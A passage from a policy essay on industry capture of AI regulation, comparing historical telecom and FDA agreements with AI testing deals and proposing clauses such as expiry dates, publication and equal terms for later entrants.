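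Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule free of industry influence would be worth 100 to the public. If lobbying cuts its value to 60, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If lobbying cuts the value to minus 10, the capture is strong, and officials should repeal or replace the rule. Industries can also capture policy by weakening rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A voluntary agreement that a company offers in order to prevent a useful law could be an example.

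### Why resemblance proves little

A rule's resemblance to a company's earlier agreement does not by itself meet any part of the standard. Officials may have reused the wording to save time, or the company may have adopted the practice early because it expected the law. The agreement and the rule may also share a source. AT&T's neutrality pledge and the FCC's later rules, for example, both drew on the principles of 2005.

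Trade groups lobbied against the stricter parts of California's SB 53, and legislators then cut the maximum penalty and removed the audits. These changes favoured the industry, but they don't prove capture, because the first draft was not necessarily better for the public. To prove capture, someone would have to show that the audits were worth more than they would have cost.

The purchasing clause for civilian agencies fails the test at a different point. Companies openly asked for changes and got a narrower licence for the government. But that licence also limits what officials can do with an AI system, which may well be good for the public.

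AT&T's 1956 decree comes closer to capture than either. The lawsuit's stated aim was competition in telephone equipment, but the government dropped its main demand and settled on the basis of AT&T's own list of concessions. But nobody knows whether the government would have won at trial, and the free patents helped inventors in other industries, so if this was capture, it was probably the weak kind.

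### Early evidence from AI policy

In January and February 2024, months before the first US testing agreements, researchers held 17 interviews on industry influence over AI policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

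- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews):** steering officials towards particular problems and solutions.
- **Advocacy (13):** lobbying, private meetings and social events.
- **Academic capture (10):** funding researchers, or supplying computing power they depend on.
- **Information management (9):** withholding facts about models, or releasing only favourable ones.
- **Status (7):** using the prestige of executives and engineers.
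- **Media capture (7):** paying for sponsored content, or hosting events with news outlets.

One interviewee said that announcements of voluntary promises, such as the White House commitments of 2023, in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 is consistent with that motive, but it is equally consistent with legislators finding a good practice and wanting every large developer to follow it.

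Most interviewees did not think US AI policy reflected capture at the time, though many worried about how much influence industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out rivals. If so, Stigler's original worry may matter less in AI than corrosive capture does.

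The study is a useful but limited early result. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed people a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The study counted how many interviews covered each channel, which doesn't measure how much the channel changed policy. Interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether a policy has moved away from it.

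Lobbying has grown a great deal since then. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the following quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

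The subject of the lobbying may matter more than the amount spent. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department to discuss topics including AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Commerce Department runs CAISI, so Anthropic was lobbying the department that tests its models. That is a reason to watch the relationship, though it doesn't show that the lobbying affected any test.

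Election spending is better evidence of intent. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, openly seeking to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). But the donors disagree on some policies. For example, Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI lobbied against it. None of these sums shows that a policy changed, or that the public was worse off as a result.

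The evidence on staff movement is thinner. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of corporate influence, across 27 patterns, in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. Some instances involved former policymakers who went to work for AI companies. The study used articles about four major events, and journalists tend to report the most striking moves, so it cannot show how common such moves are. Wei's interviewees disagreed about whether these moves mattered yet. One expected companies to be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

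Officials also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know their own ignorance seek advice from dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the advice they give. Testing agreements could reduce this dependence, because government staff can examine a model for themselves. But the agreements could also deepen it if staff avoid criticising a company for fear of losing access. One way to tell is to see whether testers publish unfavourable results about companies that cooperate with them. Outsiders could no longer check this after CAISI halted its public reports in June 2026.

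### The dispute over informal pressure

Some agreements begin with an official's warning that something worse may follow. In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, the legal scholar who welcomed AT&T's neutrality terms in 2006, defends such warnings in fast-changing industries. He thinks an agency facing a new technology otherwise has two poor options. It can write a rule that will last for years based on facts it barely understands, or it can leave the industry alone while its habits form. A warning given in a speech, letter or private meeting is quicker than a rule and easier to change. Wu finds such warnings much harder to justify in settled industries.

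One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, told internet providers to respect four freedoms for their customers, though no FCC rule required it. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and within a month the company had signed a consent decree and paid $15,000. The FCC based its 2005 principles largely on Powell's speech, so the merger conditions and general rules on neutrality can be traced back to his threat.

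Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, replies that Wu overlooks other ways for an agency to gather facts. It can investigate, hold workshops, or open a rulemaking and later drop it. The FCC, for example, asked for public comment on net neutrality in 2007. Brito also doubts that officials can tell a fast-changing industry from a settled one. If they can't predict where an industry is going, they will make the same mistakes in threats as they would in rules.

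Brito's other main objection is that agencies can make threats without court review. A company can challenge a rule in court, but a judge may refuse to consider a warning because the agency has not yet taken final action. Brito gives the example of the FDA's warning letters, which may lead government buyers to avoid a company, yet courts have often treated challenges to the letters as premature. Wu answers that a company can ignore a threat and see whether the agency carries it out. But as Brito says, agencies would have no reason to make threats if companies could safely ignore them.

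Wu's argument is strongest when officials can learn the facts only by working with the companies, and when a company loses little by refusing. The first AI testing agreements come close to meeting both conditions. A regulation written in 2024 might have required tests that were useless for the models of 2026, and officials would have learned less from a workshop than they did from access to an unreleased model.

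Brito's case is strongest where a company has much to lose by refusing and the request has little to do with the agency's job, as with the employment policies that Verizon gave up to win approval for a purchase. In a recent example, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly threatened broadcasters over the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. Reid (2026) argues in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning* that the episode shows how hard it is to get a legal remedy even for an open and unlawful threat.

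Anthropic won a ruling against the Pentagon in August 2026, but only after it had refused the demand and officials had formally punished it. A court has little to review when a company complies, as OpenAI did that summer when it agreed to limit a new model to customers the administration had approved.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, takes a position between the two, accepting threats as a short first step but warning that they can "calcify" into weak long-term policy. The FDA handled software in medical devices informally from the late 1980s, and its approach became outdated as computing changed radically. Cortez contrasts this with the FCC, which soon turned its net neutrality threats into binding rules. Courts later struck down the main rules, so an agency following Cortez's advice also needs clear legal authority to make its rules binding.

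### Twelve cases compared

The table scores twelve arrangements on six features. "Fallback" means the government had a workable alternative if negotiations failed, such as a lawsuit or a refusal. "Open to rivals" means competitors could use what the deal offered or get similar terms. "Outside evidence" means that evidence from someone other than the company was available while the arrangement was in force, and that the public could check it.

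| Case | Fallback | Published | Open to rivals | Fixed end date | Outside evidence | Who interprets the terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsbury letter, 1913 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Attorney general | Local competition faded |
| AT&T decree, 1956 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | A court | More invention elsewhere, monopoly kept |
| AT&T decree, 1982 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | A court | Long-distance competition, then a statute |
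| Carrier security agreements | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Security agencies and the FCC | Standard questions and deadlines |
| AT&T neutrality pledge, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | FCC | Lapsed |
| FDA user fees | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | FDA | Faster reviews, disputed safety |
| Accelerated drug approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | FDA | Earlier access, late proof |
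| Velcade refund | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | NICE, using a blood test | Access, then mostly secret discounts |
| AI safety frameworks | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Companies, then states | Binding publication, no duty to halt |
| CAISI testing agreements | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly | The parties | More access, no public results |
| Pentagon's any-lawful-use term | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Mainly the government | Policy for all vendors |
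| AI chip payments | Yes | Later | Later | No | Partly | Commerce Department and customs | General rule, sales to China stopped |

The government seems to do better when it can still act against the company after signing. Having a fallback doesn't explain the outcomes by itself, because the government had at least a partial one in eleven of the twelve cases. AT&T faced a serious antitrust threat in both 1913 and 1982, but the 1913 letter ended the threat, while the 1982 decree kept the company under a judge's supervision.

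Access for rivals is more clearly linked to improvement, but it has to cover what they lack. The 1956 decree gave rival telephone makers access to patents, but they lacked customers. A small AI developer could be in a similar position if it had access to the government's test methods but could not become an approved supplier.

Openness to competing suppliers can also remove a protection. When Anthropic insisted on its two limits, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Competition usually helps a buyer get a better price, but here it helped the Pentagon avoid a restriction on its own conduct.

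The power to interpret an agreement matters most when circumstances change. The attorney general was free to ignore complaints about Kingsbury's letter, while rivals could take complaints about the 1982 decree to a judge. Velcade's terms left less to interpret because they depended on whether a patient's M-protein level had halved. But a good interpreter can't make up for bad terms. The 1956 decree protected AT&T's monopoly even though a court supervised the decree.

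Publishing an agreement helps outsiders more when it is still a draft than after it is signed. Independent telephone companies could read Kingsbury's letter only after the government had accepted it. GSA published its AI clause as a draft, so objections could still change it.

The two cases with fixed end dates were AT&T's pledge, which expired with no rule to replace it, and the FDA's fees, which Congress keeps renewing. An end date forces somebody to decide whether to keep an arrangement, but by then the people deciding may have a strong interest in keeping it.

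Outside evidence is the least common feature in the table. It may be more useful for revealing bad outcomes than for producing good ones. For example, an official count of unfinished trials helped show why Congress needed to strengthen accelerated drug approval. Without such evidence, officials can't tell whether the policy they are copying worked.

Entrenchment looks most likely when a dominant firm controls the route to customers, only officials interpret the deal, and nobody measures its effects. The Kingsbury letter had all three features. The 1982 decree, the best example of improvement, combined structural change with a judge whom rivals could approach. The evidence for each pattern comes mainly from one case, so both are better treated as hypotheses to test on other agreements.

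### Problems with the comparison

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of six features. Even with yes-or-no scores, the features could combine in 64 ways, and the table could contain at most 12 of them. The cases are also not independent, since three are settlements with the same telephone company and two involve the FDA. Anyone who scores an old case also knows how it ended, and may be tempted to find the features they expect.

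Famous cases are over-represented, and agreements that lapsed seldom leave much of a record. Suppose governments make 100 agreements, of which 10 become lasting rules and 90 lapse. If historians write about eight that lasted and five that lapsed, a reader of those 13 cases will conclude that about 60 per cent of agreements last, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Only one of the twelve arrangements in the table simply expired. A less distorted comparison would start with every agreement an agency signed in a given year and follow all of them.

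Many outcomes also mix public benefit with private advantage. FDA fees brought patients useful drugs sooner and gave companies a regular role in negotiations over the agency's work. Two people who agree on these facts could still judge the result differently, as learning if they care most about speed or as weak capture if they care most about independence.

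## Terms that keep an agreement open to revision

Negotiators cannot know whether an agreement will serve the public well, but they can include terms that make a bad one easier to correct. All of these terms have been used elsewhere, and any of them can fail.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law or agreement on a set day unless somebody renews it. This shifts the burden of acting from the people who want to change the arrangement to the people who want to keep it.

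An Israeli study described by Oxford Law Blogs (2017) found that most of the temporary laws it examined had expired, although critics often assume that legislators renew such laws out of habit. But a law can expire without anyone having checked whether it worked. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49 per cent of all legislation in Israel's first parliament to 15.41 per cent in its nineteenth.

Many US states require legislative staff or auditors to review an agency or law before it expires. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all fifty states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. That finding doesn't show whether the remaining rules are better, because good rules can lapse as easily as bad ones. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarises research by Jones and Quandt, concludes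 that sunsets work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice, and that otherwise they become "symbolic deadlines". The advice is sensible, but some of the research's estimates are hard to believe. According to Cicero Institute's *New Research*, one type of sunset raised output per person by roughly 27 to 60 per cent over time. States that adopted it probably also differed from the others in ways the researchers could not account for.

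The 2015 US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats shows that a deadline can fail to produce a settled decision. Congress set it to expire after ten years. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group, describes what followed. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it after six weeks and then extended it only for short periods. In August 2026 the Senate voted for another extension, to 11 December. The senator whose committee handles the law had said he would block a longer renewal unless he got unrelated policy changes. Meanwhile the administration had launched GOLD EAGLE, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws with AI companies, which relied on the law's protections. The deadline gave one senator bargaining power and left companies unsure of their legal position.

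An expiry date could also weaken the government's position in an AI testing agreement. If the agreement lapses, the government loses access to unreleased models, but the developer can still sell its products. The agency would therefore need to finish its review well before the end date, as the FDA and drug companies try to do with user fees, and keep its access for a short period if talks run late.

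### Publication

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the US Secretary of State to send Congress the text of international agreements that did not go to the Senate as treaties. If immediate publication would harm national security, the president could send the text only to the two foreign affairs committees, under an order of secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* explains that State Department regulations excluded non-binding commitments. Officials could therefore keep an arrangement from Congress by making it non-binding.

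Congress closed much of that gap in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the Secretary must now also submit "qualifying non-binding instruments", describe the legal authority for each document and publish much of this material online. The word "qualifying" leaves room for dispute, and the State Department (2023) wrote the criteria for which documents count. The department makes many of the agreements itself, so it has a large say in which ones it must disclose.

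The act does not cover agreements with companies, but a similar law for AI would have to include non-binding documents from the start, since many testing agreements take that form. It could also copy the act's arrangement for sensitive texts, so that at least some legislators could see the parts withheld from the public.

Without a duty to publish, outsiders have to request an agreement's text, and they may get it only after companies have started to follow it. In August 2026 Protect Democracy requested the text of the federal framework for reviewing AI models, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It sued on 1 September. A White House official had already said that the documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation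 framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Officials later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Outside review of a settlement

The Tunney Act of 1974 lets outsiders object to a federal antitrust settlement before it becomes final. Congress passed it after the Nixon administration let the conglomerate ITT buy an insurer, amid accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican convention. The Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement at least 60 days before it takes effect, describe the alternatives it considered and answer public comments. The company must disclose its contacts with the government, except those its lawyers in the case had with the department. A judge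 then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

Judge Greene used this power to demand changes to AT&T's 1982 decree. Such results are unusual, and The Capitol Forum's *HPE/Juniper* (2025) calls the review "typically a rubber stamp".

The case it covered tested the act severely. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from completing its $14 billion purchase of Juniper, a rival supplier of wireless networks for businesses. The department's antitrust officials wanted the companies to sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE appealed to more senior officials, who settled less than two weeks before trial. HPE agreed to license some of Juniper's software and sell Instant On, a product line with about 0.1 per cent of the market.

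A group of states joined the case and spent almost three months gathering evidence. In its *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found two breaches of the act. The companies had left out contacts with Justice Department, intelligence and defence officials, and the government had named a trial as the only alternative it considered, though it had proposed a much larger sale of assets. The judge approved the settlement anyway. He could not reject it solely because of how the parties had reached it, and he had to consider that the government might lose at trial or drop the case, leaving the public with nothing.

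Public comments led to small improvements, such as removing a limit on how many Juniper employees the software licensee could hire. The states also revealed much that the public would not otherwise have learned. After the ruling, legal experts asked whether the Tunney Act still had any practical effect, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). The case suggests the act is much better at exposing a deal than at changing one, at least when the government is willing to drop its lawsuit.

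No court reviews an AI testing agreement. A reviewer with power to reject one would face the same difficulty as the judge, because a refusal could end the government's access to models. It may be more realistic to let the reviewer publish an opinion on the agreement and demand a list of the alternatives officials considered.

### Equal terms for later entrants

An equal-terms clause entitles a newcomer to the deal that an earlier company received. Under the clause in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a local telephone company that agreed to connect its network with one competitor had to offer the same terms to any other competitor that asked.

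At first a newcomer could choose single provisions from different agreements. If one newcomer accepted a higher connection fee in return for faster repairs, the next could demand the faster repairs without the higher fee, so the local company had good reason not to offer faster repairs to anyone. In 2004 the FCC required newcomers to take an agreement as a whole, which made such trades possible again. Secrecy could also defeat the clause, because a newcomer could not ask for terms it had never seen. State regulators penalised the carrier Qwest for failing to file some of its agreements.

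Newcomers to AI testing have a similar problem with the federal framework, which is unpublished. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that met officials at the White House accepted it. Even if newcomers could read the framework, identical terms for every company could favour the largest developers. A requirement to build a $5 million secure facility would hardly matter to OpenAI but could exclude a start-up with 40 employees. The agency could offer such a company the use of a government facility instead.

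### Independent evaluation and the case for secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes two changes to the review process under Executive Order 14409. Its main objection is that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside party can catch errors.

1. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
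2. NIST would publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to models. An organisation would qualify because of the function it performs. NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

The research centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government. A centre funded by the Defense Department might hesitate to contradict it about a model the military wanted to buy. The proposal therefore protects assessors better from developers than from officials, and CAISI's recent history suggests that political pressure is also a risk.

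The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a different model in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Developers may choose when to hire assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to be most useful. Some assessors would only check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions, while others would run tests with independent methods. An agreement should state which kind it requires, because a careful check of a weak test can still miss a dangerous capability.

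A testing body needs capacity as much as independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI under which developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. If five developers each released three models a year and the centre could finish only 12 reviews, three of the 15 models would reach the public without a completed review. Yet De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants release to be the default when time runs out, because officials could otherwise delay a product indefinitely without giving a legal reason. Both concerns are sound, so a testing body that is given a deadline also needs a budget large enough to meet it.

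Secrecy is justified for the test questions and for some other information. Hackers could exploit a software flaw described in a report before anyone had repaired it. Attackers might also learn where to look for an unreleased model if the names of trusted partners were published. Neither reason applies to the rules of the process, such as a developer's right to appeal.

De Mooy points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. But a developer could keep a model just below a published threshold, particularly one based on computing power, which doesn't account for improvements made with little extra computing power after the main training. De Mooy therefore suggests using a public threshold only as a first screen and adding tests for dangerous capabilities.

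### A date for public rules

An agency can promise to replace private agreements with a public process by a certain date, or once a certain number of companies have signed. Without such a promise, a temporary arrangement can become permanent, as the cigarette companies' testing programme did after the FTC suspended its rulemaking.

The promise works better if missing the date has a consequence. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages. The law banned putting any listed waste in the ground if it had no standard by May 1990. This gave companies that needed to dispose of waste a reason to want the rules finished, and the agency issued the last group in May 1990. A hard deadline can also produce hasty rules, so it has to leave enough time to write them properly.

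CAISI cannot write binding regulations for developers, but it could publish its standard agreement for comment, as GSA did with its AI purchasing clause. De Mooy suggests ending the federal framework's authority if officials repeatedly fail to report on their reviews, unless Congress renews it.

### Sample clauses for a testing agreement

The following wording is an illustration, not the text of any real agreement. "The agency" is the government testing body.

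| Subject | Sample clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | This agreement ends after 24 months. The parties may renew it only in writing, after the assessor has published its report. If talks are unfinished, the developer's duties continue once, for up to 90 days. | Renewal out of habit, or a sudden loss of access |
| Publication | The agency will publish this agreement and its legal basis within 30 days. It will put security details in an annex and send that to the responsible committees of Congress. | Terms that legislators and newcomers cannot read |
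| Equal terms | The agency will offer this agreement, as a whole, to any developer that meets published criteria. It will explain any differences publicly. | Better private terms for early signatories |
| Assessment | By month 18, an assessor paid by neither party will report publicly on the number, length and effects of the tests. | A renewal decision without evidence |
| Test results | The agency will publish its conclusions within 90 days of a model's release. It will leave out trade secrets and unrepaired flaws. | A company veto over unfavourable findings |
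| Public rules | By month 18, or when a fourth developer signs, the agency will seek public comment on its standard agreement. Until it does, it may not sign or renew others. | A private text becoming the standard unnoticed |
| Other duties | Signing does not count as compliance with any other law or give an advantage in government purchasing. | A testing deal turning into a compliance shortcut |

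These clauses are weak because only the agency and the developer can enforce them. If the White House told the agency to stop publishing results, only the developer could object, and it might prefer that the results stay unpublished. Congress could solve this by putting the duties to publish and consult into a statute that outsiders could enforce. The ban on new agreements is also risky, because an agency that was late with its consultation could lose access to models for reasons unrelated to safety.

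### Whether companies would still sign

Developers might refuse such terms. The federal framework is voluntary, and a source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). A company might decide that this goodwill isn't worth the risk of a published test result that customers or opposing lawyers could use.

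How many developers would refuse depends on what the government can do without a deal. Suppose the clauses would cost a developer $5 million and a suspension of its models would cost it $500 million. If it sees a 2 per cent chance that refusing will lead to a suspension, its expected loss from refusing is $10 million, and it should sign. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and it should refuse.

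The US government has shown that it can impose such a loss. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. But officials had never used export controls for a similar purpose, and a court might not let them do so again. Companies that signed out of fear would have reason to withdraw once the threat faded. A statute that required testing would give the agency a steadier alternative to a deal and let companies challenge its demands in court.

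Some evidence suggests that publication alone does not deter companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere all signed memoranda that the UK government published, although those documents require little that a company would find embarrassing. Most of the sample clauses likewise place duties on the agency, not the developer. The clause on publishing test results is the most likely to make a company refuse. An agency with little bargaining power could leave that clause until the first renewal and still insist on an end date, a public text and equal terms.
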